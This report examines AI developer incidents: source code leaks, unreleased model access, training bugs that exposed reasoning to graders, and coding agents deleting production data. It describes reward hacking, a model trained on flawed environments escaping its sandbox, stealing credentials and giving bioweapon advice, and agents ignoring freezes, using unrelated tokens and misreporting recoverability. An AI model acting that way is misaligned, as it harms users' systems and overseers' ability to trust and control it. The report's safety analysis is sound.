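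According to InfoQ, Anthropic builds Claude Code with Bun, a tool that generates source maps by default. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* attributes the map to a bug that made Bun generate source maps even when developers had turned them off. Neither explains why the map was in the package. Trend Micro attributes that to the list of files for npm to leave out, which had no entry for source maps. As with the blog, the system published whatever nobody had excluded. npm also lets developers list the files to include, in which case it leaves out almost everything else.

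*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Paz thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, but that Anthropic denied this. In ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blames the process and says such errors are "never an individual's fault". Anthropic has an interest in denying a violation, but it also knows what happened, while Paz was judging from outside. Anthropic's version is hardly more reassuring, because if staff followed the normal process, that process had no effective check for a very large file that should never have been there.

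### The earlier leaks of the same code

Nolan also reports that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025. InfoQ says that versions from 2025 included full source maps and the 2026 release was reportedly the third such error. In *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map* (2026), CodePawl, a developer writing on a community site, dates another leak to about September 2025. All three accounts were written after the 2026 leak. The February incident is therefore probable, but the September one needs better evidence.

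After the February leak, Anthropic removed the software and took down the public code, but this did not protect later packages. An automatic check that rejects any package containing a source map would take only a few lines of code, and Anthropic had 13 months to add one. It may have added a check that stopped working when the team changed its build tools, but nothing in Cherny's account suggests this.

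The version number 2.1.88 suggests dozens of releases in that series alone, so even three faulty packages would be a small share of Anthropic's total. That would still be a poor record, because a single error of this kind permanently exposes the code and can't be corrected afterwards. Cherny said his team had improved the automation after the 2026 leak and planned further changes. Outsiders can partly verify this by downloading each new version and checking for a source map.

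### Why Anthropic could not recall the code

Security researcher Chaofan Shou announced the leak on X, and within hours people had put copies in thousands of GitHub repositories. Anthropic withdrew the package the same day. By then, GitHub users had copied the code more than 41,000 times, according to WeAreDevelopers, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Hacker News later reported 82,000 copies. Copying a repository on GitHub takes one click, so these figures reflect curiosity more than use, but anyone with a copy could publish the code again.

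Anthropic then sent GitHub copyright notices. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that the first request covered a network of 8,100 repositories, which Anthropic later cut to one repository and 96 copies. The first request had also included copies of Anthropic's own public repository that contained none of the leaked code. Meanwhile, someone had produced a rewritten version called Claw-Code, according to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas behind it, so a takedown notice may not work against a rewrite. A notice also can't remove copies from private computers.

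Within a day, criminals were offering malware on GitHub as "leaked" Claude Code. Trend Micro found that the download installed one program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and another that routes other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer. The company identified 104 repositories with related keywords created within a week of the leak, and confirmed that two of them distributed malware. The same criminals had probably been impersonating other software since February, under more than 25 brand names, so they would have been attacking people without the leak, though it gave them a more effective lure.

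Some early reports also exaggerated the danger. The Hacker News first described five suspicious npm packages as preparation for an attack on people who tried to build the leaked code. It later added that Anthropic appeared to have reserved the package names itself to prevent such an attack.

### Unreleased models served to the public

The best-documented case of accidental access to an unreleased model involves OpenAI's o1, which was then public only as a preview. For about two hours on a Friday in early November 2024, users could reach what seemed to be the full model by changing part of a web address. OpenAI told Tom's Guide that it had been "preparing limited external access" when it "ran into an issue" (*OpenAI’s o1 model leaked on Friday and it is wild*), but did not confirm which model users had reached. Tangermann's *OpenAI Accidentally Leaked Its Upcoming o1 Model* quotes the same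 statement.

OpenAI did not explain the fault. If a changed address was enough, its servers must have accepted requests for the model, which was missing from the menu, without properly checking whether the user had permission. During those two hours, people could use o1 about five weeks before OpenAI published its safety report on the model, dated 5 December (OpenAI, 2024). The company has not said what safeguards were running at the time.

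The evidence is weaker for a possible second case, from April 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, briefly saw GPT-5.5 and several internal models in a menu. Some said they had run prompts on GPT-5.5 before it disappeared. The report relies on users' screenshots and posts, and some people suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within two days, with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". If OpenAI showed these models by mistake, the early access to GPT-5.5 probably mattered little. The internal models are a greater concern because OpenAI may not have prepared any of them for public use.

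GPT-5.4 is a less convincing example of accidental access. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Accidentally Leaks GPT-5.4 (And We Tested It)*, OpenAI leaked the model's name in public code changes, which it removed within hours. eWeek also says it tested the model before release, but it interpreted part of the model's internal name as a sign of an A/B test, in which a company deliberately gives some users a different version.

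Anthropic had a more serious access problem with Mythos Preview, though this was a deliberate intrusion, not an accidental publication. The Next Web reports that a small group on the chat service Discord gained access on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, apparently by guessing its web address from Anthropic's usual naming pattern. Fortune (2026) adds that one member was a contractor whose position helped the group. The group was still using the model two weeks later, when Bloomberg reported the breach. Anthropic said the group seemed to have come through a supplier's systems and that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. As with o1, the model's protection seems to have depended partly on outsiders not knowing its address.

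### How much harm these incidents caused

The Claude Code release exposed no model weights or customer data, and many of the program's secrets were already available. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that outside developers had already reverse-engineered the program, so the main news was the list of features Anthropic had built but not released. InfoQ quotes a commenter who pointed out that anyone could already read the model's instructions in the published program.

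Readable code makes attacks easier to plan. Straiker, an AI security company quoted by The Hacker News, warned that attackers could now study how Claude Code shortens long conversations and write malicious instructions that survive the process. Straiker sells protection and was describing only a possible attack, but the warning is plausible because attackers no longer have to work out the design from scrambled code.

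The accidental publication of the Mythos draft may have done some good. The public learned about a potentially dangerous model 12 days before Anthropic announced it, and the draft gave attackers no access to the model. If more companies deliberately disclosed such models early, outsiders could question their plans without relying on an employee's mistake.

The reply that these incidents did little harm is therefore largely right, but the next one could do more, because the default settings would have published a more sensitive file just as readily. Developers presumably guard weights much more closely than blog images, so the Mythos leak is weak evidence about the safety of weights. The open cloud storage that InfoQ describes is more worrying, because companies commonly keep large files, including model weights, in this kind of storage.

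The size of model weights would give a developer some time to withdraw them after an accidental release. At 100 megabits per second, the Claude Code source map takes about five seconds to download. One terabyte of weights, an illustrative size, would take about 22 hours, or just over two hours on a connection ten times as fast. Anthropic took hours to withdraw Claude Code. If it reacted as quickly to exposed weights, it might stop most people on home connections from finishing the download, but someone with a fast server could already have a full copy.

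## Engineering bugs in training and serving models

An engineering bug can change how a model behaves without exposing anything to outsiders. Vetting users does little about this, because even careful users get a model that doesn't behave as the developer intended.

### Where a bug can enter

Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of example conversations. Next, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets a score, called the reward, for each attempt. Each task is packaged in an environment with its instructions, the tools the model can use and a grader, which is often another AI model. Training adjusts the model's weights to make behaviour that earned a high reward more common.

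A training run involves far more attempts by the model than people could read, so a faulty grader can reinforce the wrong behavior for a long time. Bugs often don't crash the run, which can finish even if the reward has the wrong sign or a dataset is missing.

Serving software sends each user's request to a machine that holds the finished model's weights. The machine calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), picks a token and repeats the process. A bug at this stage can make the answers worse without changing the weights, so the developer only has to fix the software. The effects of a training bug stay in the weights until the developer trains the model further or goes back to an earlier saved version.

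### The reward sign error of 2019

OpenAI researchers described an early case in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training a language model to continue stories in a happy tone. People chose between continuations, and a separate model learned to turn their choices into a reward, *r*. To keep the text natural, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Training therefore maximised

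*r* − *βK*,

where *K* measures the drift and *β* sets the size of the penalty.

A bug introduced while reorganising the code flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The two changes apparently cancelled out for the penalty, so training maximised −*r* − *βK*, where *r* is the reward and *βK* is the penalty. In theory, the ideal model multiplies the original probability of each continuation by e^(*r*/*β*). With *β* at 1, a continuation that scores two points more than another should become about 7.4 times as likely relative to it, but the bug made it about 7.4 times less likely.

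The model therefore learned to write fluent text that people would hate. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt a bad run, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any factory worker stop the production line.

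### Grading a model's reasoning by accident

Recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) explains that OpenAI relies on reading this reasoning to catch misbehaviour. If a grader also sees the reasoning and penalises anything troubling, the model may learn to stop writing down its bad intentions while still acting on them. Anthropic gives the same reason for hiding the reasoning from graders, but both companies have failed to keep it hidden.

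OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that graders had seen models' reasoning in some training runs, contrary to its policy. It discovered this by building a detector and scanning past runs. OpenAI shared a draft of its disclosure with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and revised it in response to criticism. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

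OpenAI argued that the exposure probably did little damage. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well monitors can use the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. However, the evidence rules out only a large effect. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 attempts in every million, too few for OpenAI's measurements to detect. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) But if training covered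 ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guessed, that share would still amount to 150 million tokens of training that discouraged the model from mentioning such a wish. The reviewer put the chance that the exposure had suppressed evidence of this kind at about 3%.

Even then, the model's reasoning would probably reveal any attempt to do something damaging. Developers are more likely to lose early evidence that something is wrong with the model's goals. Most of OpenAI's supporting experiments applied more pressure than its released models had experienced, but they tested other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. The reviewer also said the evidence would not convince anyone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

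Anthropic had exposed reasoning more often, in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites this figure from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published on 7 April 2026. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 also had a separate, much smaller leak near the end of its training, which Anthropic had already noticed.

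Anthropic's August 2026 risk report revised the figures and added more models. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the revised figures and treats them as minimums, because Anthropic had repeatedly thought it had removed nearly all the leaks and then found more. The August figure for Mythos Preview is 5.1%, lower than the 8% reported in April, possibly because the newer figure counts only episodes that changed the weights.

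Redwood Research argued that someone could have caught the 8% leak by reading 100 random examples of what the graders saw. If a share *s* of episodes is exposed, the chance that 100 random episodes include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *s*)^100.

| Model | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that a sample of 100 includes one |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% |
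| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

The criticism is therefore fair for Mythos Preview but too harsh for Opus 4.6, because a reader would have needed about 1,500 examples from Opus 4.6 for a 95% chance of seeing the problem. A better method, which Redwood Research also proposed, is to have software change only the reasoning in random episodes and check whether the reward changes. This would work on any number of episodes. Redwood guessed that a reliable process for catching such faults would take a couple of person-weeks to build.

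According to thezvi, Anthropic believes the exposure substantially damaged monitors' ability to use Mythos Preview's reasoning. It bases this on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model pursues a hidden harmful task while a monitor tries to catch it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he attributes most of that to ordinary training. A model that learns to tidy up its answers may also tidy up its reasoning, even if no grader sees that reasoning.

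### Anthropic's month-long freeze

The leaks were part of a wider problem. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and the backlog of faults was growing. Many of these faults allowed reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward by cheating instead of doing the task.

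In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also adding many disclaimers, which earned it a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version saved before these habits appeared and changed the training environments that had caused them.

When Anthropic traced the exposed reasoning to several misconfigurations, it also found other problems in code that had grown messy over time. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software beneath them. During the freeze, the staff responsible for the environments tested and repaired them, and each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run. Environments and rewards must now follow an agreed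 specification, with technical measures to keep reasoning out of the reward.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

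Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and a monitor flags 90 of those along with 90 sound ones. Half of all flags are then false, so reviewers get used to dismissing them. If they wrongly dismiss a fifth of the correct flags, they let through 18 flawed environments, while the monitor misses only 10. In this example, improving the monitor's detection rate would help less than making its warnings more precise or harder to dismiss. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissal and working on precision, but it has not published how many correct flags its reviewers dismissed.

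The freeze was an expensive and serious repair, but it may not have ended the leaks. The 2.7% figure for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is ten times that for Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has not said whether those episodes came before or after the rebuild.

### A model trained on 80 flawed environments

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested how flawed environments could affect a model. They trained a model of the same class as Anthropic's Opus on 80 of the company's own environments. In each environment, either a model had cheated during a real run or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. The researchers then ran the trained model in simulations, with another AI model simulating the computers it was using, and compared it with the version from before this training.

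The trained model did more than cheat on its tasks. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked another company's systems to get an answer key, even after describing the target as real. The earlier version never attacked anything without authorisation. The trained model also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making bioweapons when it seemed that a grader would reward it.

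The defects were ordinary software faults, such as a grader that accepts a shortcut. The model learned from them to do whatever would satisfy a grader, even in situations unlike those it had trained on. An engineer who wrote such a fault might have expected it to affect only the model's behavior on that grader's task.

But the experiment does not show that a few bad environments in a large training mix would have the same effect. The researchers chose all 80 environments for their flaws, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over 10% of the environments in its production mix, and some of those had faults unrelated to cheating. Qi and colleagues consider their model a plausible proxy for what Anthropic might have produced without its efforts against reward hacking. That is possible, since earlier filtering had already removed some bad environments from the mix. Training several models with different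 shares of flawed environments would test the idea better.

Qi and colleagues found that the model seemed well behaved on tasks without a clear grader, and that ordinary alignment tests gave little sign of the problem. Thezvi reports that it also cheated less when the researchers described a task as a test for cheating. A developer that made this error by accident could therefore get good safety test results and release the model.

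Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to incidents in which its models acted recklessly in test environments left connected to the internet. In a later analysis, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause and acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour.

### Missing and unwanted training data

Errors in assembling data can have similar effects. While testing early versions of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic found that they would follow almost any harmful instruction in a system prompt, the text a business uses to set up a model. In a simulation, one version set up as a shopping assistant for illegal markets searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card reports that staff had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts.

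Anthropic did not think the omission was the only cause, and fixing the problem took several kinds of extra training. The behaviour was very rare in the final model. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had examined an early version and advised against deploying it even internally because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic attributed most of Apollo's findings to the same obedience to harmful prompts. Staff get early versions first, so an omission like this one affects them before anyone else.

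Opus 4's training data also unintentionally included about 150,000 published transcripts from an experiment on deceptive models, without the text explaining that the scenario was fictional. An early version of the model sometimes behaved as if the scenario were real and talked about a chicken company from the experiment. Anthropic corrected most of this behavior and began marking such transcripts so that filters could remove them. It could no longer rely on tests related to the experiment for this model, because the model had seen the material.

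According to thezvi, Anthropic found in 2026 that misconfigured filters had again let the transcripts into the training data for several generations of models, and that other websites had copied the transcripts before the markers existed. Anthropic now suspects that every production model whose training data runs past December 2024 was trained on at least some of them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had its own model Mythos 5 review the August risk report, and that the model's criticisms included the repeated failure of this kind of filter.

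Another bug affected a dataset meant to teach the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to admit bad behaviour. The training should have rewarded only the confession, but it gave the bad behaviour equal weight. At that stage, the model was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview had been to continue a harmful answer that someone else had started. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the error. That was the right decision, because the experiment with the 80 environments suggests that ordinary tests could miss any remaining damage.

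### Faults in serving

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping causes:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.
- A misconfiguration on servers using Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of three models, producing odd characters and broken code.
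- A hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip, interfered with the step that narrows the choice of the next token to the most probable ones.

Anthropic serves its models on three kinds of chip. The faults therefore had different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints did not point to one cause. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic conceded that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. On the forum Hacker News, the programmer Mike Hearn pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check individual pieces of code.

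More tests might not have been enough. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug from March 2026 in its coding agent. To save money, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later step. The model therefore continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole system and trial use by staff.

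Those checks missed the bug partly because it appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code and the related code it affected, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic now plans to give its automated reviewer more of the surrounding code and to have more staff use the exact version customers get.

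### How long the faults lasted

The dates for the serving faults come from InfoQ and Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025). Their dates for the compiler bug differ slightly.

| Fault | Duration | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reward sign error, 2019 | One night | The finished model's output |
| Corrupted output, 2025 | 3 to 8 days, depending on the model | User complaints |
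| Compiler bug, 2025 | 10 days to nearly two weeks | User complaints |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code, 2026 | 15 days | User complaints |
| Routing error, 2025 | 30 days | User complaints |
| Bioweapon filters off for Anthropic's contractors | 11 months | Not public |
| Reasoning exposed to graders at OpenAI | Several models | A scan of past training runs |
| Reasoning exposed to graders at Anthropic | Several models | Anthropic's own analysis |
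| Unwanted transcripts in Anthropic's training data | Several generations of models | An inquiry into a recent model's behaviour |
| Dataset missing from Claude Opus 4's training | Unknown, but over before release | Tests for harmful behaviour |

The faults that annoyed customers ended within about a month, while most of those that affected only safety lasted far longer. This is to be expected, since customers complain about broken code, but nobody complains that a filter failed to block them or that a model's reasoning has become less candid. The missing dataset is an exception because Anthropic's testers were already looking for the behaviour it was supposed to prevent.

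The developers chose which faults to publish, so the table can't show how long a typical one lasts. OpenAI and Anthropic may catch many safety faults within a day and never mention them. Other faults may still be undiscovered. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research had praised the company for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training.

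## Coding agents given more permission than the task needs

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code and commands, normally with the permissions of the person who starts it. If those permissions exceed what the task needs, one wrong assumption by the agent can destroy a live system within seconds. The human error usually comes earlier, when someone grants the access for convenience or without knowing how much it covers.

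### How an agent gets its access

A coding agent works in a loop in which the model proposes a command, software on the user's computer runs it, and the model uses the output to propose the next one. The operating system treats each command as the user's own, so the agent can read any file the user can read, including files that contain passwords and API keys. Cloud services accept those keys no matter who sends them. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes a case at his employer, the hosting company Railway. An agent used a customer's key to ask Railway to delete a database, and Railway's systems handled the request as they would have handled a person's.

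According to Anthropic, users can run its coding agent, Claude Code, in a manual mode that starts with read-only permission and asks before editing a file or running most commands. But Claude Code now usually starts in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. This saves the user many interruptions, but no person sees most commands before they run.

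Excess permission is what Reason calls a latent condition. An engineer with too much access normally uses only what she needs, but an agent that meets an obstacle may try whatever its credentials allow. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and get help, while an agent tends to keep going and can make things worse. He has a reason to emphasize the agent's role, since his company's software carried out the deletion, but the other cases mostly fit his description.

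### Agents that confused test and live systems

Software teams usually separate the live system that customers use, called production, from the copies they use for development and testing. An error in a copy does little harm, so people give agents more freedom there. That freedom becomes a problem when the agent can also reach production.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the project was also under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to production. The agent deleted the production data anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin, wrongly, that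 he could not restore the data.

The freeze evidently left the agent able to write to the production database. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and that the company had started to separate development and production databases automatically. This suggests the excess permission came with the product, and Lemkin may never have knowingly granted it.

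*What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), by the security company Secure.com, describes a July 2026 case in which a developer connected an agent directly to the live database of a personal project, gave it broad access, and told it to run whatever commands it needed. The agent ran a migration, a command that changes a database's structure, on the live database instead of a safe copy. Ten minutes later, every table was empty. Secure.com, which has an interest in alarming readers, took the story from the developer's Reddit post.

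A small mistake in setting up a computer can also cause a coding agent to delete a live system. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website from a new laptop. Because of such a mistake, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to remove, and it erased the network, the services and a database with years of course data. Amazon's support staff helped him recover the data. He later wrote that he had "over-relied" on the agent by letting it handle the changes from start to finish.

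### Amazon's Kiro outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and its own engineers use. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let Kiro change a system that shows customers what they are spending. Four people told the Financial Times that the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours.

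Two safeguards should have stopped this. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". AWS also normally requires a second person to approve such changes, but employees said the engineers involved had not needed that approval. They also said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the human operator.

The damage stayed small because the outage affected one minor service in one region. In its public reply, Amazon called the event brief and blamed "misconfigured access controls". It said the same problem could occur with any tool or a manual change. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

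Employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon coding tool had caused a second, earlier outage. Amazon first told the newspaper that user error explained "both instances" and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are compatible if the second incident happened outside AWS. Only the December outage is well established, because Amazon and the employees agree on what happened.

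### PocketOS

The database that Abdelwahab describes belonged to PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their businesses. Its founder published a detailed account the day after the deletion, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Together with Railway's account, it gives this sequence:

1. Someone at PocketOS created a Railway token (a kind of API key) for adding and removing web domains, and left it in a file. The token could do almost anything in the company's Railway account.
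2. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the test environment. It was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a problem with a login credential.
3. The agent looked for another credential and found the domain token in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
4. It sent Railway one request to delete a storage volume, on the assumption that this would affect only the test environment. The volume held the production database.
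5. Railway deleted the volume immediately. If someone had deleted it through the company's website, Railway would have waited 48 hours.
6. The volume's backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest, but it eventually recovered everything.

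Accounts differ on how the agent got access to production. The Freedom of the Press Foundation says the developer gave it access. Crane says nobody did so knowingly, and Railway's description of a token stored on the customer's machine supports him. If Crane is right, a rule against giving agents production access would not have prevented the incident, because the company believed it was already following one.

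Crane and Railway also disagree about whether customers could limit what a token could do. Crane says they could not. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Both are partly right. Railway's narrower tokens limit where a customer can use them, for example to one project or environment, so a token for the test environment would have prevented the deletion. But Abdelwahab mentions no ordinary token that allows only changes to domains, so a token created to manage domains in the production environment could probably still have deleted the database.

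PocketOS shares some of the blame. The Daily WTF, a site that collects programming failures, criticises Railway's unrestricted tokens but also PocketOS's decision to store one with its code. Railway's documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups and recommends making separate copies. Crane calls that warning "buried". PocketOS's belief about the token looks like an honest mistake, but relying on backups that would be deleted with the volume was closer to negligence.

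Crane relies heavily on the agent's written explanation, which lists the safety rules it broke. The agent wrote it afterwards, when Crane asked for one, so it is poor evidence of why the agent sent the request. But the agent's instructions included a rule against destructive commands, and the agent broke it.

### Why watching the agent is not enough

In September 2026, a developer working on his own Windows computer lost tens of thousands of files in under two minutes. He had asked Claude Code to update a mirror (a copy) of his project. The agent could not update the mirror with the existing script, so it wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first (Antipov, 2026, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*).

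The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 48,218 from the live project and 7,332 from the old mirror. It also damaged the local record of earlier versions, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The agent told him to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

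The script deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, an average of 468 per second. If the rate was steady, a person who stopped it after 30 seconds would have lost about 14,000 files. To lose no more than 100, they would have had to stop it in about a fifth of a second.

Requiring approval before each command would not have solved the problem either, because a single command ran the script that deleted everything. Approving each file separately, at five seconds each, would have taken the developer 77 hours. He would reasonably have approved the script as a whole, and the flaw in how it handled junctions is easy to miss.

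The agent at PocketOS sent a single request, so there was no series of actions to interrupt. A safeguard against this kind of error therefore has to limit in advance what the agent can do, or make the result reversible.

The figures for the loss of 48,000 files come from one person. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* notes that he has since deleted his Reddit post, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of the loss. Developers can also be wrong about the cause. One publicly blamed Claude Code for wiping his unsaved work, then found that a tool he had built was doing it. Still, the account of the 48,000 files is technically plausible, and similar reports keep appearing. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, an agent mistook a user's home folder for a temporary backup. Collections of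 such reports cannot show how often agents delete files by mistake, because they omit the many tasks that end without trouble.

### User error, product design or model fault

Amazon attributes the Kiro outage to the user. Crane blames Railway and Cursor for the design of their products, and says he will write separately about the model's responsibility. According to Fortune, Lemkin complained about the agent, asking how anyone could use a tool in production if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". The table lists one thing each party could have done differently in each case.

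| Incident | The user could have | The product could have | The model could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Kept a separate copy of the data | Kept the two databases apart | Obeyed the freeze |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Given the agent a narrower role | Enforced a second approval | Proposed a repair that kept the service running |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Kept the token out of the agent's reach | Delayed the deletion | Asked before deleting anything |
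| Emptied database, July 2026 | Connected the agent to a copy | Blocked the command on a live database | Checked which database it was changing |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Kept a remote copy | Kept deletions inside the mirror | Checked for junctions |

Almost any one of these would have prevented the loss or made it minor, so finding one party at fault does not rule out that others contributed. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. Gizmodo fairly replies that it was an agent that deleted it, but this does not show that agents make such errors more often than people. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that they do, and the newspaper's report gives no error rates for people or agents.

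Each explanation leads to a different remedy. If the user is at fault, the employer will turn to training and stricter rules, which do little for someone who does not know that a token is too powerful or that a folder is really a link. If the model is at fault, a better model should help, but people also trust better models with more work. A model that makes a tenth as many destructive errors per task will make just as many in total if staff give it ten times as many tasks.

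Changing the product is usually the most reliable remedy, because a safe default also protects people who never think about the danger. Amazon blamed the user, but it still went beyond training staff and made peer review mandatory. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS did not require peer review for these tools until after the incidents.

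### Agents inside AI developers

Of these cases, the Kiro incident most resembles internal use at a frontier developer, because the company's engineers were running the company's own agent on live systems. It became public through employees who talked to a newspaper. A company can usually keep quiet when its agent deletes an internal system, so a lack of public cases from inside frontier developers would be weak evidence that such incidents are rare.

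An agent at a frontier developer could also expose a model's weights, which restoring a backup would not undo. An agent with administrator rights over cloud storage can often change who may read a file as well as delete it. The agent at PocketOS used a credential meant for something else to get past an obstacle. If an agent at a frontier developer got past an access error by making a storage folder public, it could expose any weights stored there. Vetting the employee who started the agent would not prevent this.

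### Remedies for agents

The first remedy is to give each agent its own credentials, which cover only the current task and expire when the task ends. The company can then tell from the logs which actions were the agent's, and can cut off the agent without locking out the employee. But this fails if the agent can still read the employee's keys, as the PocketOS incident shows. The agent therefore needs to run in a separate environment that does not contain the employee's files, and it should not have administrator rights there. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, a user reports that an agent with such rights deleted large parts of a live Windows server after a simple request to synchronise some code.

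Railway now offers AI tools a connection with short-lived credentials, and the user chooses which projects the agent can reach. An agent that finds an older token on the same computer can still bypass this connection and send requests directly, as the agent at PocketOS did. Abdelwahab's claim that the connection makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

Agents should also have no standing access to production. An agent can prepare a change in a test environment, and a separate system can apply it to production once a person has approved it. This is slower, and engineers with an outage to fix will be tempted to bypass it. For emergencies, a company can grant wider access for an hour at a time, with a second person's approval. The approver needs to see what the change will delete, because a description such as "repair the environment" would have hidden the danger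 in the Kiro case.

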